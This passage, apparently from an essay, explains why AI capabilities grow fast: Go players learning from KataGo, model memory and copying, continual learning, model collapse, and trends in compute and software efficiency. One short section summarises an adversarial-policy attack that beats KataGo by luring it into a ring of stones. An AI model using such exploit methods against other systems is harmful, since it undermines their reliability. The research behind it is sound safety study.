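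Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had departed from all recorded sequences, yet later moves also improved. Before 2016, moves that took a game into a new sequence scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on Shin and colleagues' quality index. Afterwards, the difference was 0.09. Players could still have copied general ideas, or moves from programs other than KataGo.

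This resembles the catch-up argument in reverse, with people learning quickly from what a machine had already worked out. Most professionals had apparently been improving slowly, but they got clearly better within two years once they had a much stronger player to learn from.

Beheim found only a modest and brief disruption in openings. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to what it had been before AlphaGo. Variety rose moderately, and no new families of openings appeared. These findings are compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves, while Shin and colleagues looked at the first 60. Professionals mostly kept their openings and played better in the moves that followed.

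They could keep them because many of the openings were already good. Programs that learned without human games came to prefer similar ones. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite a study that replayed 300 years of human games and asked a program similar to AlphaGo Zero for its choice in each position. The players' moves matched the program's choices more often over time, and the increase became steep after 2017. The earlier increase can't have come from imitation, because no such program existed yet. Human players had been slowly finding better moves on their own, which makes Ke Jie's verdict look too harsh.

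Some other changes that people attribute to AlphaGo also began before it. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. Since 2016, professionals have left more of these connections unresolved, as the programs do, but the trend started after 2008, when professionals were still much stronger than any program. Early programs may have contributed, but so may online play.

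In chess, elite players improved more steadily. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million of their moves and found gradual progress over four decades, with no significant effect so far from the newest neural-network programs. Chess programs had already overtaken the best players by about 2000 and kept improving, so chess players didn't suddenly gain a far stronger program to learn from, as Go players did. Chess players may still have more to learn from programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program trained by self-play, and showed examples to four of the world's best grandmasters. Afterwards, the grandmasters tended to find the program's moves more often, though four people are a very small sample.

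People may lose what they learn from a machine once the machine is gone. Brinkmann and colleagues had chains of eight players solve a planning puzzle, each after watching the previous player's attempt. When an algorithm was the second player, the next person did better, but the gain soon disappeared further down the chain. People were reluctant to copy solutions that began with a large loss, even when the loss paid off later. Go players can avoid this problem by consulting the program again.

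### How to beat a superhuman program

Strong Go programs also turned out to have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Strong human players could learn the trick and win with it without a computer's help.

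KataGo had trained on millions of games against itself, but few of those games could have included an opponent who played like this. Self-play therefore doesn't guarantee that even a highly rated program will play well in every position. The weakness probably has little effect on Shin and colleagues' results, since professionals rarely build such rings in normal games.

### Why other fields may be different

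AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can learn very quickly without inheriting human knowledge. Language models might not have learned as quickly without human text, because few of their tasks have Go's advantages. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so it could work out the position after any move without trying it in the real world. Each game ended with a clear winner, and self-play always provided an opponent of about the same strength.

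Simulated games could also be played very quickly. A farmer trying to improve a crop usually has to wait a year for the next harvest. With one trial per farm each year, 1,000 farms would need 4,900 years to complete as many trials as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. A computer simulation of crops could be much faster, but scientists would need to know a great deal about how plants grow to build one, while a perfect simulation of Go requires only the rules.

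## Memory, copying and what is lost between generations

Copying probably contributes more to AI's rapid improvement than memory does, though memory gives it some advantage. Many people credit AI's better memory because of comparisons like the one between AlphaGo Zero and a human Go master. AlphaGo Zero kept what it learned from every game in one network, which DeepMind could store and run again at any time. When a Go master dies, all that remains of their knowledge is what students and books have preserved.

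### Three kinds of memory

A language model can draw on its weights, its context window and external storage. The weights hold what the model learned in training. The context window is the text the model can process at once, such as a question, the documents that come with it and the answer so far. The model loses this text when the conversation ends unless a program saves it. External storage consists of files and databases the model can search.

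Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much the weights can hold by training small models on random strings. A random string has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by storing it. The number of bits stored is

m = H + log₂ p

where H is the number of bits needed to write the string down without the model, and p is the probability that the trained model gives to the string. A string of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, has an H of 704 bits. If training raises p to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the weights hold 604 of those bits.

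As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the computer memory for each weight from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. Other estimates are mostly lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 when networks learned random labels. The result depends on what the network has to store and how long it trains, and nobody has measured the largest models this way.

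At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with 100 billion weights could hold 360 billion bits, or 45 gigabytes. English text carries about one bit per letter, by Claude Shannon's estimate, so this is enough for about 600,000 books of 100,000 words each. But a training set of 10 trillion tokens would fill about 75 million such books, so the network could store at most about 1 per cent of it word for word. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models store individual passages until they run out of room and then rely more on patterns that many passages share. Hendrycks may be right that an AI could retain nearly all the books on one subject, but it couldn't do so for everything it trains on.

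People seem to remember much less. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult has learned about a billion bits, 360 times less than this network could hold. His estimate covers what people can recall or recognise, but not skills such as walking. People probably remember less because they take in far less text. The brain probably has room for more, since it has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, a thousand times as many as the network has weights.

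Context windows have grown quickly. The standard version of GPT-4 accepted 8,192 tokens in 2023, or about 6,000 words, and several developers now offer about a million tokens, or 750,000 words. A person can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once. But longer windows need much more computation, because the standard design compares every token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. Models also tend to miss details more often as the text gets longer.

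External storage gives AI the least advantage, because people have libraries and computers too. Anyone with a search engine can find most of the documents a model can. The model reads a 300-page report in seconds or minutes, while a person needs most of a day, but this is an advantage in speed rather than memory.

### Exact copying

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton distinguishes mortal from digital computation. In mortal computation, what a system has learned depends on the quirks of its particular hardware, which could be a brain or a low-power analogue chip. The knowledge is lost when that hardware dies. A younger system can learn from an older one only by imitating what it does, which Hinton calls a slow and painful process. In digital computation, the same weights work on any suitable machine, so they can outlast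 the hardware. The drawback is that digital computers use much more energy and require very precise manufacturing.

A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. A connection that carries 100 gigabits per second can transfer them in under three minutes. Bringing up a child takes 20 years, about four million times as long. The copy can do everything the original can. *Time Without Death* (2026) points out that human groups keep losing members, along with knowledge they never put into words, and keep taking in newcomers who know nothing. A group of AI agents does not have to lose members or take in new ones who know nothing.

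Copying preserves a skill but doesn't improve it. Progress in Henrich's model comes from the few learners who surpass their teacher, and an exact copy never does. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that beats the Go program KataGo works against every copy of it. A thousand people who had learned Go separately probably wouldn't all have the same blind spot.

### How copies learn together

Copies are most useful during training, when developers can give each one different text and combine what they learn. Suppose that there are K copies with the same weights. Each copy k uses its own text to calculate a gradient gₖ, which gives the direction of change for every weight that would most increase the error. The training program averages the gradients and applies the result to all the copies:

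w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Apart from rounding, this is the same step one machine would take if it processed all the text itself. The copies stay identical, and each has now learned from text it never processed.

Training takes only weeks because many chips can train the same network at once. The 6 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train a network with 100 billion weights would take a single chip about 475 years at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ten thousand such chips could finish in about 17 days if they lost no time waiting for each other. By contrast, if ten thousand people each read a different part of a library, each would still know only that part.

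Pooling also has diminishing returns. Each copy computes its gradient from a small sample of text, so the gradient contains random error. Averaging across K copies reduces this error only by a factor of the square root of K, so 10,000 copies make it 100 times smaller. Beyond some point the update is accurate enough that adding more copies hardly speeds up learning.

People can't average their brains, because no two brains have the same wiring. Networks trained separately are also hard to average. Suppose that in one network the first unit detects horizontal lines and the second detects vertical lines, while in the other the roles are reversed. Both networks work, but averaging their weights would produce two units that each respond a little to both kinds of line. Pooling what copies learn works best when they start from the same weights and combine their updates often.

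### A sentence and a weight update

In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview excerpt from CEOInterviews, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they share an update. Speech carries far less. The table compares an update with a sentence and a book, counting each letter of English as one bit. It assumes that a copy calculated the update from a million tokens of text and sends each weight's change as a 16-bit number, so the total is higher than Hinton's figure.

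| What is sent | Bits |
|---|---|
| A sentence of 20 words | about 100 |
| A book of 100,000 words | about 600,000 |
| The million tokens behind one update | at most 17 million |
| An update to a trillion weights | 16 trillion |

The update has 160 billion times as many bits as the sentence, but most of them carry no new information for the other copies. All the copies already have the same weights, so the only new information comes from the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a million tokens carry at most 17 million. The copies could have sent each other the text instead, in about a millionth of the space, but then each copy would have had to learn from it separately. Human readers have to learn this way, and each person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens.

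In his abstract for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture in June 2025, Hinton claims that copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". This figure depends heavily on what one counts. His claim that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person is easier to check, at least for the amount of text. A person would need 400,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, which is nearly 7,000 times a reading life of 60 years. This comparison doesn't measure how much of that text a chatbot knows.

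*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also lists sharing experience and gradients among the advantages of digital systems, but warns that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn from. If a doctor chose a treatment because of how a patient looked but didn't mention that in the notes, a system trained on the notes could learn the wrong reason for the treatment.

A Korean opinion article, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, argues that Hinton misleads the public about how AI copies learn and share knowledge. It objects that chatbots don't learn while people use them, and that parallel hardware often produces slightly different results from the same weights. The first objection is more serious, because the instant sharing Hinton describes takes place in training and mostly stops when a company releases the model. The second matters little, because tiny rounding differences rarely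 change what a model can do.

### Learning after release

Most deployed models have fixed weights. When a chatbot seems to learn from its users, usually a program has saved notes from earlier conversations and put them back into the context window. An agent that spends a week learning how a company's software works keeps only what it has written down, while a new employee would remember much of it without notes.

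Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said in September 2025 that AI would need continual learning, "which we don't yet have", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). Continual learning means gaining new knowledge and skills in sequence without losing the old ones. Neural networks are bad at this because they use the same weights for many purposes, and new training changes all of those weights.

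A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show how this happens. It should output w₁ + w₂ = 2 for input A and w₁ = 0 for input B. If both weights start at zero, training on A alone raises each to 1. Training on B alone then lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because B doesn't involve w₂. The network now gets B right but outputs 1 for A. Weights of 0 and 2 would have been right for both inputs, so the network had room for both tasks. It forgot A because it was no longer being trained on A. If training alternates between A and B, the weights approach 0 and 2.

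Developers use the same remedy and mix old examples in with the new ones. This adds a lot of work to a small update. Training a network of 100 billion weights once on a book of 100,000 tokens takes only about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, a hundred-millionth of the original training run. Most of the work in an update goes into preserving and retesting everything else. When developers change the network's design, they usually start again from random weights and repeat the whole training run.

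Another method is to train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. Adapters can also store only a limited amount. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 2 bits per added weight on one model, though longer training might have increased this. Adapters don't fully prevent forgetting, because they still change what the whole network does.

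In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues compared these methods by teaching a small model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent when training changed all the weights and by 71 per cent with an adapter. It fell by only 11 per cent when the model had a large table of memory entries and training changed just the few entries most specific to the new facts. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that models forgot less with reinforcement learning than with training on finished answers, even when they learned the new task equally well.

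These experiments are much shorter than a career, or even a month in a new job. But some companies have already found a way to keep narrow systems learning. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that it updated the model behind its code suggestions several times a day. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to offer the kinds of suggestions that users accepted rather than ignored. Releasing a new version and collecting the responses took about two hours. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. This is close to the sharing that Hinton describes, since one user's reaction can improve everyone's copy. The method works because the task is simple and the system gets millions of quick responses, whereas a lawyer may have to wait months to find out whether an argument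 worked.

### Passing knowledge down a chain

Deployed models that rely on written notes pass on what they have learned much as people do. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, tested how well this works for people. They had 80 people, in ten chains of eight, play ten unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next player, who could edit it before passing it on.

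The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. In most games, the chains of players got as far as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives. The typical message passed to the next player grew from two sentences to six. When one player did badly, the next often recovered, because the good advice was still in the message. Very little seems to have been lost between generations. However, the games were simple enough to explain in a few sentences, and a message would help much less with a skill like playing the violin.

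In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, find goals in the right order on a small grid, or plan a short route between cities. Each new agent started untrained but could watch the best agent of the previous generation. Its chance of seeing that agent fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero, so by the end it had to act without that help.

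The chains of agents did better than a single agent with the same total experience. On the digit task, the new agents after the first handover already beat a single agent trained for as long as five generations. The single agent had settled too early on what it learned first, while a new agent could keep the good parts of its predecessor's behaviour without the bad habits. Resetting part of the single agent's network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best. So starting an AI from scratch can sometimes work better than copying an old one exactly.

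In one version of the experiment, the agents first practised with an artificial teacher. If the teacher was too accurate, they relied on it too much and explored less for themselves, but if it made too many mistakes, they never learned to learn from others. Human pupils may also rely too much on a teacher who is always right.

Later experiments used language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a game in which they could give resources to each other. The more successful half survived each round, and new agents could see the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over ten generations, while groups running on OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. Seeing the previous generation's strategies was therefore not enough to produce progress. These were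 small games with older models, so they provide little evidence about how much today's systems could accumulate over years.

### Training on a model's own output

Developers also pass knowledge from one model to the next by training new models on text that earlier ones wrote. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that a model that trains naively on its own output tends to lose the rarest parts of what it learned.

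The loss comes from sampling. Suppose that a fact appears once in every 1,000 passages, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 passages for the next model. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The next model can't learn a fact that its training text doesn't contain, so the loss is permanent. If each new model trains only on 1,000 passages written by the one before, the chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 84 per cent after ten generations. With 10,000 passages, the chance of losing it in the first generation is about 1 in 22,000. Real models also make mistakes, which the next model learns as if they were true.

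In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10 per cent of the original text in each round of training, the models got only slightly worse.

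Shumailov and colleagues threw away most or all of the old text each time, which developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. They worked out the effect mathematically for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the error from the original data. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

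1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times as large, however many generations follow. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models. Keeping the real data therefore prevents a collapse, but it doesn't make the generated text any more accurate or add anything new.

Checking a model's output can add new information, as it did when AlphaGo Zero trained on its own games. Developers can likewise keep only the generated proofs and programs that pass a test. They have no such test for essays or business plans, so errors are more likely to build up in those.

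### How much of the speed comes from memory

Memory helps explain how a model can cover so many subjects, but not why capabilities have risen so fast since 2023. GPT-4 already had fixed weights, external storage and knowledge of far more subjects than any person. But context windows have since grown about 120-fold. A day's programming produces far more code, error messages and notes than GPT-4's 8,192-token window could hold, so today's time horizons would be very hard to reach with that window. A long window is not enough by itself, though. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in 2 million tokens in 2024, and at the end of that year OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of only 40 minutes.

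Copying explains more, mainly because it lets thousands of chips train one network together. If the chips couldn't pool their updates, a training run that now takes weeks would take centuries, and most of the contrast with a human childhood would disappear. Pooling can't explain the recent rise by itself either, since developers also trained GPT-4 this way. But it lets developers use more computing power, and they have added a great deal since then.

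Exact copying matters less from one model to the next than Hinton's argument might suggest. When developers train a new model from random weights, it inherits none of the old model's weights, only the designs and data that they reuse. When they continue training an existing model, they keep nearly all of its abilities and can work on improving them, which a human teacher can't do with a pupil. Companies rarely reveal how often they use each method, so outsiders can't say how much of the recent progress depends on exact copying.

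## Computing power and its share of the growth

Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, the computing power used in the largest training runs rose about 25-fold. Developers also found better algorithms and better data during those years, and it is hard to separate the three contributions, though many people think computing power explains most of AI's progress. Comparing a training run with a human life is also hard, because nobody knows how much computing a brain does.

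### A training run and a human life

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a person. Signals cross the connections between a brain's neurons roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, it needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software.

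At that rate, 20 years of a brain's activity come to

10¹⁵ × 20 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

where 3.16 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though neither company has published a figure. The table compares these with 20 years of a brain across Carlsmith's range.

| Brain, operations per second | Brain, 20 years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
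|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 3,200 times as much | 79,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 32 times as much | 790 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | a third as much | 8 times as much |

GPT-4's training may therefore have used anywhere from less than one childhood's worth of computing to thousands of times as much. Grok 4's training used more than a childhood's worth at every value in the table. But Carlsmith allows for higher values, with a chance of up to 10 per cent that matching a brain would take more than 10²¹ operations per second. In that case, even Grok 4's training would amount to less than a thousandth of a brain's computing over 20 years.

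Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is an estimate of how much computing power would be enough to match a brain, not a measurement of how much a brain uses. A more efficient program might need far less. The table also leaves out the millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain.

Still, the central estimate helps explain why training is so much quicker than growing up. A brain takes 20 years to perform 6 × 10²³ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, perform the same number in less than two days.

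### Clock speed and thinking speed

Hendrycks' comparison of chips with neurons suggests another reason: each chip thinks much faster than a brain. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. But a thought takes many ticks, and *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works out how long one takes a language model, using Nvidia's A100 chip as the example.

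Just fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each multiplication has to last about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. A large model has about 100 layers, with at least two such multiplications in each, and every layer has to wait for the one before:

100 × 2 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

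The model can therefore produce about 50 tokens per second, and the clock ticks about 28 million times for each token. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, perhaps nine times what most people read in a second. Newer specialised chips have produced more than a thousand tokens per second with some models, but that is still only a few hundred times reading speed. Hendrycks' figure of 11 days of thought per second is far too high for today's language models.

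The advantage of chips comes mainly from how much they can do in parallel. A model must finish one token before it starts the next, but in the 20 milliseconds that takes, a chip can work on many conversations. During training, a chip can process many passages at once.

### How much text a child needs

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on some 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is at least 110,000 times as many.

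The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how well a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may use at most 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the category. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, but only on the contest's own tests, which mostly cover grammar and simple language understanding. No entry could write software or pass a law exam. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but this rarely helped much.

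The winning team in 2023, from the University of Oslo, trained its model on the same text hundreds of times. Hu and colleagues (2024) found that entries in the following year's contest generally did better if they used more computing. So developers can, to some extent, make up for missing text with extra computing.

Children may do something similar. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 4 × 10²³ operations in 13 years, or 4,000 trillion for each word the child hears. Training a network with 400 billion weights takes about 3 trillion operations per word. The child uses over a thousand times as much computing per word, though most of what a brain does has nothing to do with words.

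Children also learn from what they see and touch. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) estimates that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second to the brain. By the age of four, a child's eye has sent about as many bits as it takes to store 15 trillion tokens of text. But much of this is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without it, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words.

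Models may not be catching up with humans at learning from limited data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that they have become much better at it over the past few years. He thinks developers have mainly given them better and more varied data. If so, models train faster than children grow up despite learning less efficiently, because computing power lets them get through so much more material.

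### How training compute has grown

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold per year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which means it doubles about every five months. *From AGI to ASI* gives a rate of about fourfold per year over the last decade.

Developers buy more and better chips and run them for longer. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold per year since 2016. Higher spending therefore accounts for a little over half of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from getting more operations for each dollar. Large technology companies can pay for the higher spending out of their profits from advertising, software and cloud services. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors,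 who expect AI to earn much more in future.

Human culture had no comparable source of growth. If brains stayed about the same, humanity's total computing power could grow only with the population. The population was about 4 million in 10,000 BC, by the estimates Kremer used, and is about 8 billion today. That 2,000-fold increase took 12,000 years. Training compute grows by as much in less than five years at the recent pace.

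Humanity still has far more computing power than any training run. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 8 billion brains take about a minute to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as many as it took to train Grok 4. But people use most of that power to live their own lives, and they can't pool what they learn.

### Limits in power, chips and money

Training compute can't grow fivefold every year for long, partly because it needs so much electricity. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a company would need about 145,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 700 watts each, the chips would use about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. Three more years of fivefold growth would require 125 times as many operations. Even if chips became 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, the power needed would rise to about 4.6 gigawatts, roughly the output of four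 or five large nuclear reactors. Companies can reduce the power needed at any one site by training for longer or across several sites.

The supply of chips may run short as well. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that AI chips took up about 15 per cent of the capacity of chip factories in May 2025. That share could double fewer than three times before AI chips took up all the capacity, and further growth would require new factories. Redwood Research expected the growth in compute to slow by around 2029 because of limited factory capacity or investment. Growth in capabilities might not slow until two or three years later.

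Money would run out too. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost keeps rising 2.4-fold per year, it will reach about $80 billion in five years and over $6 trillion in ten, about a fifth of what the American economy produces in a year.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) considered several of these limits together and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. A run of that size would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's training, so compute could keep growing about threefold per year until then, but not fivefold. They expected power and chips to be the tightest limits.

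### Software progress and effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability, due to better algorithms or data. Suppose a model needed 10²⁵ training operations to reach a certain score last year, and a new one needs only 2 × 10²⁴. Software has become five times as efficient. A developer who still uses 10²⁵ operations gets a model as good as last year's software would have produced with 5 × 10²⁵, which is called the effective compute.

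Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted standard texts. They started from a formula that relates a model's error L to its number of weights N and the number of tokens D it trained on:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. The estimate assumes that better software has the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages each year, and uses the percentages that best fit the data. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, so software became nearly 3 times as efficient each year.

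Between 2014 and 2023 this would amount to a gain of 22,000-fold. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold in those years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Because the two factors multiply, people usually compare their logarithms:

log 10⁶ / log (2.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.58

By this measure, added compute accounts for 58 per cent of the growth and software for 42. Under a second method, which averaged the effect of each improvement over every possible order of the improvements, compute accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the gains in performance. Ho and colleagues caution that nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving directly. The figure comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years.

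### How fast software improves

Later estimates vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one capability score C and assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 points per year. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within each generation differ in size but not in software. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

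exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

But the result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20.

Epoch AI's post also lists an estimate by Scher and another by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table shows the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in one year. The ranges are not all defined in the same way.

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
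| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a few years, so there is little data. The 2024 estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill has calculated that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the Epoch post, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that software progress is fast, because several different methods suggest it is.

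Epoch's best guess is meant to cover all stages of training, but the other estimates mainly cover pre-training. Developers have published too little about their reinforcement learning compute for anyone to work out its trend.

### Gains that depend on scale

If software became 10 times as efficient every year, it would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from December 2024. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the gains by rebuilding and retraining older designs.

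The researchers began with a small modern network and replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer parts improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements since 2012 made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, but some of the gains overlap. Even with published estimates for improvements the researchers didn't test, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

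Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes to see whether the gains grow with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since about 2018, with the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. For each design, the avoidable part of the error fell with training compute C according to

L − 1.9 = A · C⁻ᵅ

with an α of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's error falls faster, so its advantage keeps growing. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the advantage by

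10^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4

Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 352 at the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² operations.

A second improvement that depends on scale is a better balance between network size and the amount of text. Under an influential rule from 2020, developers were supposed to spend most of their extra compute on larger networks. With 100 times as much compute, they would have made the network 29 times larger but used only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that it is better to increase both about equally, which here means roughly tenfold each. Correcting the mistake reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels but made little difference to small models.

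All the other improvements together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year. Measured logarithmically, 88 per cent of it comes from the two changes whose effects depend on scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total of 22,000-fold, which is 6.5 times as large.

So developers could seem to be making software progress when they were only making larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example. Suppose that Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Even if nobody improved any algorithm in between, the usual method would show tenfold software progress. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about the choice of baseline. The efficiency of one series of ever larger Transformers rises by 63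 per cent per year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of their argument. Their networks had at most 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. They used LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ operations to draw conclusions about runs 100,000 times as large. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. Even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction would move the total saving to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curve predicts.

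The two changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried. The exact figure of 88 per cent is not very reliable, but the finding that much of the measured progress depends on scale seems fairly well supported.

### Better data

Improved training data may explain much of the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data has contributed more than new algorithms. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter their text carefully, pay experts to write more of it, and use other models to produce examples of the skills they want.

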